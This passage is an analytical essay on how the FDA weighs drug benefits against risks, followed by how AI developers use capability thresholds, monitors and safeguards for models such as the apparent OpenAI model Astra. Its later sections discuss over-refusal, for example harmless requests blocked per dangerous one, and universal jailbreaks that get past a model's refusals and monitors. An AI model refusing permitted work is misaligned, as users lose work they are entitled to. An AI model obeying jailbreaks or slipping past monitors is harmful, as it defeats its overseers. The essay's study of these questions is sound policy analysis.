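Duchenne muscular dystrophy gradually destroys the muscles, mostly in boys, and patients usually lose the ability to walk. Elevidys, a gene therapy from Sarepta Therapeutics, uses a modified virus to carry instructions for a shortened version of the muscle protein that patients lack. Patients get a single dose, which can't be reversed if they do badly, whereas a patient on natalizumab can stop the infusions.

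In June 2023 the FDA gave Elevidys accelerated approval for children aged 4 and 5 who could walk, because it raised levels of the shortened protein. A larger trial was supposed to confirm that this helped them move better. Both of the therapy's Phase 3 trials, the large trials meant to prove benefit, missed their main goal, according to *Failed Trials, Yet Full Approval of a DMD Gene Therapy* (2025), a critical report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. In June 2024 Peter Marks, who headed the FDA centre responsible, nevertheless overrode the agency's reviewers to extend approval to patients aged 4 and over, including those who used wheelchairs.

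An FDA memo arguing for approval noted that children with more of the protein also did better on secondary measures, such as how quickly they stood up or covered 10 metres. This is weaker evidence than a successful trial, because children who make more of the protein may differ in other ways that help them move.

Then two boys who could not walk died of acute liver failure, after being hospitalized within two months of their infusions. Sarepta stopped supplying Elevidys to patients who could not walk in June 2025. The next month, after a third death, the FDA asked Sarepta to halt all shipments. AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025) describes the third patient as an adult in a trial for another muscle disease, whose treatment used the same type of virus as Elevidys. Shipments for patients who could walk resumed within days. By then, American and Brazilian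 authorities had concluded that Elevidys did not cause the death of an 8-year-old boy in Brazil, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025).

In November 2025 the FDA (2025) withdrew approval of Elevidys for patients who cannot walk and kept it for those who can. According to BioCentury's *FDA’s label changes to Sarepta’s Elevidys address physician concerns* (2025), the excluded patients were less likely to benefit and more likely to be harmed. The label now has a boxed warning and advises weekly liver tests for at least three months and staying near a suitable hospital for at least two months. Elevidys was still on sale in July 2026, though Fidler's *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (2026) reported that sales were declining.

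The FDA announced this decision without estimating how often the therapy causes fatal liver failure. It ordered Sarepta to follow about 200 patients for at least a year. Even if none of them suffers liver failure, the study will rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1.5%, which is high for a fatal side effect. For children who can walk, the FDA therefore accepted a poorly measured risk for a disputed benefit. The best argument for this is that the disease will disable them anyway, and that they still have muscle that they would lose while waiting for better evidence.

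### What moves the tolerated risk

The frequency of harm explains little by itself. At approval, clozapine's main danger affected 13 patients in 1,000, and natalizumab's turned out to affect about 1 in 1,000. RotaShield's affected 1 infant in 10,000 and was usually treatable, yet RotaShield is the only one of the three that left the market permanently. The severity of the disease and the lack of alternatives account for most of this difference. People whose schizophrenia no other drug controls have much to gain from clozapine, whereas a healthy American infant had little to fear from rotavirus.

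The FDA also tolerates more harm from a drug when its benefit is well proven. Natalizumab remains on the market despite hundreds of cases of PML because it clearly prevents relapses. Two deaths were enough to end the use of Elevidys in patients who could not walk, for whom the evidence of benefit was weakest. But the FDA accepts weaker evidence when patients' need is desperate, as it did when it first approved Elevidys so broadly.

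The FDA will also accept a more dangerous drug if doctors can tell which patients are at risk or catch the harm early. Blood tests made this possible for both natalizumab and clozapine. Such safeguards have drawbacks, and the agency dropped clozapine's REMS once it thought the programme was denying patients more benefit than it added in safety.

It also matters who is harmed. MS patients could accept natalizumab's risk of PML for themselves, and their testimony helped bring the drug back. Someone who catches HIV from a partner who injects Opana ER never accepted that risk and gets no pain relief from the drug. The FDA counted that harm, but Opana ER had many substitutes, so the case leaves open how much third-party harm the agency would tolerate from a drug that patients could not replace.

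## Can benefits and risks be weighed with numbers?

The reviewers who approved lecanemab had no common unit for comparing its benefit, slower cognitive decline, with the risk of brain swelling. Decision analysts have methods that supply one. Citeline's *Benefit-Risk Math* reported in 2019 that a group of large drug companies had pressed the FDA for over a decade to adopt a quantitative formula of this kind, but the agency had kept its basic approach.

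### Why the FDA chose words

In 2009 FDA officials began studying difficult past decisions and interviewing the reviewers who had worked on them. The FDA's *Structured Approach to Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2013) explains that two experts can agree on the facts about a drug and still disagree about whether its risks are acceptable. Suppose a new drug works about as well as the existing ones but has side effects that make more patients stop taking it. One expert might want it available as an alternative, while another might approve it only if it helped patients who had not responded to the other drugs. The officials wanted a format that would show colleagues and the public where such disagreements lay.

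The FDA considered using a formula but decided against it, mainly because someone would have to give each effect, such as pain relief or liver damage, a numerical weight. It called the judgments involved "at best debatable and at worst arbitrary" and worried that a complex model would hide them from readers. Models also seemed to suit yes-or-no decisions best, whereas many FDA decisions come with conditions, like the restrictions under which natalizumab returned to the market. The FDA still wanted reviewers to quantify each benefit and each harm separately as far as possible.

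The objection that weights are arbitrary is weaker than it looks, because reviewers who approve lecanemab without numbers have still decided that slower decline is worth the swelling. They have used a weight without writing it down. The worry that models hide judgments is more convincing. Most readers can follow a page of reasons more easily than a model with 15 criteria, and a company that builds its own model could choose weights that favour its drug. The FDA now advises companies planning to submit such analyses to specify them in advance, partly to reduce bias.

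### Multi-criteria decision analysis

Multi-criteria decision analysis scores each option on several criteria, weights the criteria by importance and adds up the results:

V = Σ wᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the option's score on criterion i, wᵢ is that criterion's weight, and V is the option's overall value. The weights add up to 1. When an outcome is uncertain, analysts multiply its value by its probability, so a 50% chance of winning $1,000 counts as $500.

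In a hypothetical comparison of two arthritis drugs, drug A relieves pain in 60% of patients and drug B in 40%. Each year, 2.4% of patients on A and 0.6% of those on B get a serious infection. Nausea affects 12% on A and 15% on B. The assessors first convert these figures into scores from 0 to 100. For pain relief, they set 0 at 20% of patients and 100 at 70%. For infections, 0 means 3% of patients a year and 100 means none. For nausea, 0 means 30% of patients and 100 means none.

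| Criterion | Score, drug A | Score, drug B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief | 80 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Serious infections | 20 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Nausea | 60 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| **Overall value** | | | **A 64, B 50** | **A 53, B 57.5** |

Drug A has the better score with the first set of weights. The second set doubles the weight on infections and reduces the other two weights proportionally, which gives drug B the better score even though neither drug has changed.

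Each set of weights implies an exchange rate between serious infections and pain relief. Under the first set, one serious infection cancels out pain relief for about 6 patients, and under the second, for about 15. The ranking of the drugs switches at about 12. Two assessors who disagree about these drugs can therefore ask whether they would accept one more serious infection to relieve the pain of about 12 people, rather than argue about "the benefit-risk balance" in general.

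European regulators have been more willing to try this. Angelis and Phillips, in *Advancing structured decision-making in drug regulation at the FDA and EMA* (2020), report that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) tested the method on five drugs in 2010 and 2011, with groups of four to six experts and sessions of up to six hours. They recommend the method for drugs with many effects, or where assessors disagree, but say a description in words is enough for a drug with one or two benefits and minor side effects.

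A model can also reveal something nobody had noticed. When Pfizer compared drugs for overactive bladder, two of them scored worse than a placebo because their benefits were small to modest and their safety was poor, while the placebo was safe and helped a little. One of the two authors led the workshops behind this and similar company studies, so they are not neutral judges of the method.

Angelis and Phillips also appeal to psychology. People can keep only about five to nine pieces of information in mind at once, and a 1996 review of 136 studies found that clinicians' own predictions beat simple formulas in only about 5% of them. These findings are good evidence for using a formula to add up the benefits and risks. They are much less relevant to choosing the weights, because researchers can check a prediction against what happened to the patient but have no such check on how much a serious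 infection should count.

### Asking patients how much risk they would accept

One way to weigh benefits against risks is to ask patients. In a discrete-choice experiment, researchers show people pairs of hypothetical treatments that differ in benefits and risks, and ask them to choose one from each pair. From many such choices, researchers can use a statistical model to estimate how much each benefit and risk matters to the group.

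Researchers can then calculate the maximum acceptable risk, the highest probability of a given harm that patients would accept in return for a given benefit. If the choices show that a benefit is worth 6 points to patients, and that each extra 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of death subtracts 2 points, the maximum acceptable risk is 3 in 1,000 a year.

Johnson, Van Houtven and colleagues (2009), in *Multiple sclerosis patients' benefit-risk preferences*, asked 651 people with MS how much risk they would accept for a hypothetical treatment benefit. The benefit was one relapse instead of four, and five years instead of three before the disease got worse. In return, patients would accept a yearly risk of up to 0.38% of death or disability from PML, the brain infection that natalizumab can cause. They would accept a 0.39% risk of death from liver failure or a 0.48% risk of death from leukaemia.

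Natalizumab's actual risk was close to this limit for the patients in most danger. Their PML risk of 13 in 1,000 over the third and fourth years of treatment comes to about 0.65% a year. *Risk Acceptance in Multiple Sclerosis Patients on Natalizumab Treatment* reports that PML kills about 20% of the natalizumab patients who get it and leaves 40% of the survivors seriously disabled, although doctors had thought it was usually fatal. About half therefore die or become seriously disabled, so the yearly risk of such an outcome is about 0.34%. The comparison is rough because natalizumab's benefits differed from those in the survey, but it suggests that the patients who asked for the drug's return in 2006 were not unusually reckless.

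The FDA has used a study like this in at least one decision about a medical device. *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making* (Ho et al., 2015) surveyed 540 American adults with obesity. It found that to accept a weight-loss device with a 0.01% risk of death, a risk-tolerant patient would want to lose about 10% of their body weight and keep it off for five years. In January 2015 the FDA cited the survey when it approved the Maestro, an implant that blocks nerve signals between the brain and the stomach, even though the device's trial had missed its main weight-loss target.

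Such cases are less common for drugs. In interviews for *Design, Conduct, and Use of Patient Preference Studies*, US regulators gave several examples of decisions that took patients' preferences into account, but said this happened mainly with devices. European regulators said they seldom received such studies.

Patients' weights can also go directly into the formula for V. *Patient‐Focused Drug Development Methods for Benefit–Risk Assessments* (Holmes, Plumpton and colleagues, 2018) applied such weights to trial results for epilepsy drugs and compared the resulting ranking with the clinical one. But the weights depend on the quality of the survey answers. Respondents face no risk of death from their answers, and many find it hard to imagine the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 4 in 1,000. An average can also hide the fact that some people would accept far more risk than others.

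### Approving a bad drug or refusing a good one

A regulator can mistakenly approve a drug that doesn't work, so that patients suffer side effects for nothing, or refuse one that does, so that patients go without it. Statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors. For a trial of a given size, a stricter standard makes the first error rarer and the second more common.

The conventional limit on the first error is 2.5%, whether the drug treats pancreatic cancer or mild anaemia. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that trial designers took such figures from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does far less damage.

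Bayesian decision analysis instead looks for the threshold that minimises expected harm. Leaving out harm during the trial itself, the expected harm per patient is:

(probability that the drug is useless × chance of approving it anyway × c₁) + (probability that it works × chance of refusing it anyway × c₂)

Here c₁ is the harm done by side effects, and c₂ is the harm done by leaving the disease untreated. Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated both from US data on death and disability, on a scale where 0 is no loss of health and 1 is death. They set c₁ to 0.07 for every drug and c₂ to the severity of the disease, and assumed that half of the drugs tested would work.

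| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best false-approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), the final version of the study, gives optimal thresholds of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. On these figures, the usual 2.5% threshold is about ten times too strict for pancreatic cancer and about two times too lax for prostate cancer.

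To see why the best threshold for pancreatic cancer is so high, suppose that companies test 1,000 useless drugs and 1,000 effective ones, in trials of the size that the 2015 version recommends (1,027 patients in each group). With the 2.5% threshold, the regulator approves 25 useless drugs and refuses about 190 effective ones. With the 27.9% threshold, it approves 279 useless drugs but refuses only about 12 effective ones. When each error is weighted by the harm it does, the total is about 137 for the strict threshold and 28 for the lax one.

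This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If 60% of the drugs work instead of 50%, the best rate for pancreatic cancer jumps from 27.9% to 51.2%. The value of c₂ is more doubtful, because it sets the harm of refusing an effective drug equal to the full severity of the disease, as if the drug would have cured patients, yet the drug in the model has only a small effect. If the drug would instead remove a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the best rate under the 2015 formulas falls to about 3.5%, close to the convention that the study criticises.

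The model also leaves out how companies would respond. With a 27.9% threshold, more than a fifth of the approved drugs in the example would be useless, and companies would have more reason to test weak candidates in the hope that some would be approved by chance. These objections do not refute the argument that the threshold should vary with the disease, but they give reason to doubt the particular percentages.

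The FDA is becoming more open to one part of this approach, using information from before a trial. *Considering some anti Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, welcomes the way the agency's draft guidance on Bayesian trials treats the starting probability as pre-study information rather than a subjective belief. Using this information is a much smaller step than assigning a number to the harm from each kind of error.

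### The cost of delay

Regulators can at least roughly count the people harmed by a drug they approved, but they have a much harder time counting those who would have benefited from a drug that arrived late, or that no company developed because approval cost too much. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate the benefits lost because of the 1962 law that required companies to prove their drugs were effective.

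Peltzman estimated that the law saved consumers about $100 million a year they would have spent on ineffective drugs. But it cost them $300–400 million a year through fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million through weaker competition, according to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977). The net loss was therefore $250–350 million a year, which a later summary quoted by Healthcare Economist compares to a 5–10% tax on all prescriptions.

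The $100 million came from sales figures. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been selling useless drugs before 1962, doctors would have found out and stopped prescribing them. But demand for new drugs was about the same four years after launch as at the start, so he concluded that patients had wasted little money.

The main criticism is that sales are a poor measure of whether a drug works. A patient who gets better after taking a drug might have recovered anyway, and a doctor without a controlled trial cannot tell the difference. Seidman adds that doctors relied heavily on information from the manufacturers. At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson cited a drug that doctors prescribed often, though most experts thought they should hardly use it. If doctors kept prescribing useless drugs, sales would have stayed steady and Peltzman would have underestimated the law's benefit.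 But the true benefit would have to be about four times Peltzman's figure to cancel out the losses.

Critics also noted that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962. Peltzman had tried to account for this by modelling how innovation responded to demand. The FDA replied that the number of important new drugs had stayed stable, and that it did not know how to put a dollar value on a human life. It had measured neither the benefits nor the costs of regulation, but it told the same hearings that the benefits far outweighed the costs.

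The pharmacologist William Wardell found better evidence that delay did harm by comparing the drugs available in Britain and the United States and judging each one. Britain had useful medicines that Americans could not get, including heart drugs that some patients with asthma tolerated better than the American alternative. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and in 1974 the head of its drugs bureau conceded that some of the missing drugs offered potential gains. Delay therefore did harm, even if Peltzman's estimate of how much is unreliable.

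Regulators have little incentive to worry about the harm from delay. The FDA's commissioner at the time said the agency could not find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings into approvals were too frequent to count. Seidman attributes this to how visible the victims are. A child deformed by thalidomide has a family who can testify, but nobody can say which patients would have lived if a heart drug had come two years sooner. Peltzman weighed the two groups against each other and suggested that Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher chance of another thalidomide in return for faster access to major advances.

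### Value judgments that remain

Numbers can settle some disputes. If one drug is worse than another on every criterion, no set of weights can make it better overall. Some disagreements about weights also do not affect the decision. In the arthritis example, one assessor might think a serious infection cancels out pain relief for 6 patients and another might say 10, but both will choose drug A because the ranking does not change until the number reaches 12.

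Calculations can also reveal the weights implied by an existing rule. Montazerhodjat and Lo worked backwards from a standard trial design, which gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of approval and an effective one a 90% chance. In their model, this design is best for a disease with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients. All 25 deadly diseases they studied are more severe. Their measure of severity has faults, but a regulator who uses the same threshold for all 25 should be able to explain why.

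No calculation can show how many people's pain relief is worth one serious infection, or whether a death caused by an approved drug is worse than a death that a refused drug would have prevented. Someone also has to decide whose preferences count. A survey of MS patients covers the people who would take the risk, but a survey of opioid patients, or of an AI model's users, would leave out other people who could be harmed.

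## What happens when an AI model crosses a capability threshold?

AI developers rely mainly on capability thresholds and seldom put a model's benefits and harms on a common scale. Three current policies show how these thresholds work: Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April 2026). OpenAI's is the oldest, but OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks.

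All three policies cover help with making biological weapons. A recent OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, shows how the procedure works from start to finish.

### From the threat to the finding

The developer starts with a threat model, an account of who might use AI to cause a disaster and what currently stops them. OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if it meets five conditions. The ability must have a plausible path to severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Testers must be able to measure the ability. The threat model must be severe enough. The harm must have been out of reach with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

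In biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two main worries: a novice who tries to make a known pathogen, and an expert who tries to make a new one. OpenAI thinks the novice mainly lacks laboratory skill, especially the know-how that scientists learn by doing experiments and rarely write down.

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means help beyond what the novice could have got from the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help.

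Next come the tests. Nobody can let novices try to build a weapon, so OpenAI uses questions about laboratory work as a stand-in. It sets a bar for each test from the scores of human experts, usually at a level that only the best fifth of them reach. OpenAI reports these results for Astra:

| Test | Bar | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 56% | 63% |
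| Errors in published lab procedures (108) | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Unwritten know-how (60) | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures (156) | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The table includes the last column because the developer wants to know what the model can do without its safeguards. A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly, and an attacker may find a way to get that answer. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for testing a version that almost never refuses. For these four tests, the company instead counted every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper limit on the model's ability.

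That choice changed one result. On the know-how test, Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused about 16. It passes the 80% bar only if the refusals count as correct. It got about 86% of the questions it answered right, so it would probably have passed if it had answered them all, unless the refused questions were much harder.

Astra therefore cleared three of the four bars, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. Good answers to written questions don't prove that a novice could succeed in a laboratory, so a regulator who had to prove danger before acting would have waited. OpenAI noted that laboratory studies with real people might change its conclusion. It had taken the same precaution in 2025 with GPT-5, when it said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

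OpenAI also ran four tests for the Critical threshold, which involved predicting things such as how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra fell short of the bar on all four. These bars are less firm than the ones in the table because they are based on internal discussion, advice from outside experts and, for three of them, a survey of 14 experts.

### From the finding to the release

Once a model counts as High, OpenAI must protect its weights from theft and may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For Astra, OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added a two-stage monitor. A fast program picks out conversations about biology, then a second model checks the response and blocks it if it is too dangerous. OpenAI can also ban users who keep making dangerous requests, while vetted research organisations can apply for fuller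 access.

The company then tests the safeguards and writes a Safeguards Report. The report covers the ways the harm could still happen, how well each safeguard works, and the risk left after safeguards are in place (the residual risk). SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 83% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

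About one dangerous request in six still got an answer. OpenAI argues that a single answer is of little use because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help with many steps. If an attacker needed ten answers, and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, all ten would get through only about twice in 100 million attempts. This calculation understates the risk, because attackers can reword a request and try again, and the chances are not independent, since a trick that works on one request may work on the next. OpenAI therefore spends much of its testing on "universal jailbreaks", tricks that work on many different requests.

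The decision is a qualitative judgment. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. The leadership decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, and the model went on sale. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises this part of the policy for generally not stating how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

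### How the three policies differ

Google and Meta follow much the same sequence, but they describe the danger and the release standard differently:

| | Google | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model might help | People with low to medium resources | Novices with basic relevant training | Small groups with low or moderate skill, and skilled groups seeking worse weapons |
| How much help crosses the threshold | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | "Meaningful" help in creating a known threat | Enough to "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario |
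| Release standard | Residual risk is acceptable | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Risk falls to "moderate or lower" |
| Who decides | An internal governance body | OpenAI's leadership | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |

Google has the most graduated system. Besides its main threshold, it has a lower one for models that could contribute to attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". It also sets alert levels slightly below the main threshold so that no model crosses that threshold unnoticed between rounds of testing. A model that reaches the main threshold needs a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In judging that risk, Google may consider how many people will have access to the model, how often people have attempted such misuse, and what other companies' models already make possible.

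Meta gives the most concrete standard for biological safeguards. In an example of its criteria, a model above the moderate level must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in BioTIER, the set SecureBio used on Astra, and at least 40% when testers use typical tricks to get around the safeguards. Astra's 83% would meet the 80% requirement and GPT-5.6 Sol's 66% would not, if both companies score the test the same way. Publishing a number makes it easier to check whether a company keeps its commitment. It also shows how lenient the standard is, since a model under attack could answer 60% of the dangerous requests unsafely and still meet the 40% requirement. Meta says it may set stricter requirements for more dangerous models.

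The policies have become more similar in what they require at the highest level. In the 2025 version of its policy, Meta's instruction was "Stop" for a critical model and "Do not release" for a high-risk one. Meta has replaced these with the milder "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". It also lowered its thresholds, so more models will cross them. A model used to qualify only if it would "uniquely enable" a disaster, but now a substantial contribution is usually enough.

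OpenAI's policy still requires the company to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical threshold in biology until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. No OpenAI model has reached that threshold, but Astra became the first to reach the equivalent one for cyberattacks. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI released it anyway, with stronger safeguards. In practice, even the strictest threshold in the three policies triggered safeguards and delayed the product by weeks.

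### Where usefulness could enter

A model's usefulness could affect the procedure at almost any step, but it has a formal role in very few of them.

Before testing a model, Meta lists the model's "anticipated benefits", along with its expected abilities, intended uses and planned form of release. Meta uses this list to find comparable models, whose risks and safeguards then serve as a guide. The benefits affect neither the threshold, which depends on what the model could contribute to a catastrophe, nor the residual-risk assessment, which depends on how much of that danger remains.

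Meta's policy also has a short section called "Benefits Assessment", which argues that the company should consider benefits as well as risks in its decisions, partly so that it chooses safeguards that don't destroy the benefits it hoped to deliver. According to the section, this is hard because benefits and risks appear gradually and at different times, and because the value of benefits such as faster scientific research is extremely difficult to measure. These are fair points, but the section gives no method for comparing benefits with risks and no rule for what to do if large benefits come with a risk above "moderate".

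Google's policy has one real benefit test. A model above a threshold normally needs a certain level of protection against the theft of its weights. Google can waive this requirement if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks", because weights that anyone may download don't need protection from theft. The waiver applies only to security, so the other safeguards must still bring the residual risk to an acceptable level. This is difficult for an open model because users can remove its built-in safeguards.

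Google also considers the downsides of security when deciding how much to recommend. It recommends less protection than it otherwise might for models that are good at cyberattacks, because defenders can adapt and tighter security would have "costs to innovation". For a model that could fully automate AI research, it recommends exceptional security despite the harm to innovation. Google did this rough weighing once for each kind of danger, when it wrote the policy.

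OpenAI says a model's biological ability can lead to "discoveries and cures" as well as weapons. But all five of its conditions for tracking an ability concern harm, and so does its standard for safeguards.

No developer has to prove that a model is effective before releasing it, whereas the FDA must refuse even a harmless drug if the company hasn't shown that it works. Google deems any model that stays below all its thresholds acceptable for release as far as severe risks are concerned, whether or not the model is useful. The lack of an effectiveness requirement matters little for harmless models, because customers will soon abandon useless ones. It matters more for a model with dangerous abilities, because its developer can release it without any evidence of the benefits the public gets in exchange for the residual risk.

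### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, whereas a capability threshold concerns what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues' example of a risk threshold is a rule that a model must not raise the probability of a certain amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. Meta's "risk thresholds" are closer to capability thresholds in Koessler and colleagues' terms, because they depend on whether a model could contribute substantially to a disaster and set no limit on the probability of one.

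Risk thresholds can inform decisions directly or indirectly. In direct use, a company estimates the risk from releasing a model and compares it with the threshold. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates again. Many other industries use risk thresholds this way.

A regulator can also use the risk limit indirectly, to help decide where to set the capability threshold. Suppose the regulator decides that an AI model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly probability of a mass-casualty biological attack, and that ten novices a year would seriously attempt one. The model can then raise each novice's chance of success by at most about 1 in 10,000, and the regulator sets the capability threshold at that level of help. If a new model would raise each novice's chance by 1 in 1,000, the added risk is about 1 in 100, ten times the limit, so the developer must find safeguards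 that stop at least nine out of ten attackers. From then on, the developer can test abilities and safeguards without estimating the whole risk again for every model.

Expected benefits could also change the limit in this example. A regulator who expected AI to save many lives might accept a limit of 1 in 100, and the same model would then need no safeguards. Koessler and colleagues list three choices that anyone setting a risk threshold must make: how to weigh harms against benefits, how far to count the cost of safeguards, and how to treat uncertainty about both. A company that sets only a capability threshold also makes these choices, but nobody can see how it made them.

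The inputs are guesses, however. If a hundred people a year would attempt an attack rather than ten, the permissible amount of help falls by a factor of ten. Companies might also be tempted to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. They think regulators would be the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. The three policies follow only part of this advice. They rely on capabilities but don't contain a numerical limit on biological risk from which their thresholds are derived.

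### The case for deciding in advance

The main argument for setting thresholds in advance, rather than judging each model on its merits when it is ready, is that by then the company will have spent heavily on the model and will be eager to sell it. Koessler and colleagues argue that limits set beforehand help prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, and make it more likely that someone acts on test results. For the same reason, the FDA advises drug companies to specify their analyses before they see the data.

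Advance commitments also make the company easier to hold to account. Employees know which findings should lead to which actions, and outsiders can compare Astra's scores with the thresholds OpenAI has published. If the company released a High model without safeguards, everyone could see that it had broken its own rule. A breach would be much harder to see if the company had only promised to "weigh everything carefully."

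On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It noted that it had written the first version of its framework in 2023, well before any model came close. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. This was narrower than the halt its framework describes, but OpenAI had not yet concluded that the model was Critical. By 1 September it had reached that conclusion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It released Astra on 3 September.

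A written threshold therefore delayed a valuable product, but only by some weeks, which is a mild test of whether a company will resist commercial pressure. The company that wanted to sell the model also judged whether its safeguards were good enough. Companies can also change their rules. Meta dropped "Stop" from its policy 14 months after publishing it, and Google expects its own to "evolve substantially". Some flexibility is sensible when the science is this young, but a commitment that a company can rewrite at any time protects the public less than one that somebody else enforces.

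### Are the thresholds "risk-only"?

Critics complain that capability thresholds leave out benefits, and the thresholds themselves do. Whether Astra crosses the High threshold in biology does not depend on how many medicines it might help discover. But Astra is on sale despite being found High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity, so its users get most of its benefits.

The complaint is stronger when applied to the drawbacks of safeguards. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Security researchers often have to build a working demonstration of an attack to show that a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% with the settings for vetted defenders, so a defender without special access loses nearly all of this benefit. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)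 adds that monitoring the model for unauthorised actions has a "significant compute cost".

The safeguards in biology block a smaller share of harmless requests. SecureBio found that Astra answered 95.3% of them, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refused about 17 more of every 100 dangerous requests than Sol did. But harmless requests are surely far more common. If there were 1,000 of them for every dangerous one, and these rates held in ordinary use, Astra would turn away about 220 more harmless requests for each additional dangerous one it refused. Those would include some from students who could look up the answer elsewhere and some from scientists working on a vaccine.

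Developers do give some thought to the burden their safeguards place on users. OpenAI publishes figures on unnecessary refusals, and its advisers try to recommend measures that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Google goes further and wants each safeguard to be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Refusing 220 harmless requests to stop one dangerous one may well be worthwhile when the danger is a weapon that could kill thousands, but none of the three policies requires the developer to estimate how much its safeguards burden users, or to show that they prevent more harm than they cause. The FDA made roughly that comparison before it ended clozapine's safety programme.

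## How do AI developers weigh benefits when they decide on a release?

Since February 2026, Anthropic has required its regular Risk Reports to compare a model's usefulness with the danger that remains after safeguards. Google, OpenAI and Meta do not require themselves to make this comparison. Developers also weigh benefits less formally when they choose who may use a model and which of its abilities to block. So far, these choices have affected users far more than the Risk Reports have.

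### From acceptable risk to justified risk

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised to keep risks acceptable and did not take a model's usefulness into account. If a model crossed a capability threshold and Anthropic could not protect it well enough, even with temporary measures, the company had to replace it with a weaker model or, if the problem was theft, delete its weights.

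Anthropic said it had already weighed the risks and benefits of developing frontier models when it set the standards in its policy. It required strict safeguards for models that could help people make biological weapons, and said it saw no clear reason to expect AI to improve defences as much. It set no threshold for cyberattacks, and thought strict safeguards might be unnecessary because defenders could use the same abilities.

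Under version 3, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic assesses the residual risk of each kind of catastrophe covered, then the overall risk, and then makes its risk-benefit determination.

This is a duty to explain, not a test that a model must pass before release. Anthropic has not promised to withdraw a model whose benefits fall short, and it can release a model before publishing the Risk Report that covers it. If it releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks but need not mention the benefits. Fable 5, for example, went on sale in June 2026, and the next Risk Report followed in August. A drug company, by contrast, must explain why a drug's benefits exceed its risks before it can sell the drug.

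### Why Anthropic changed the test

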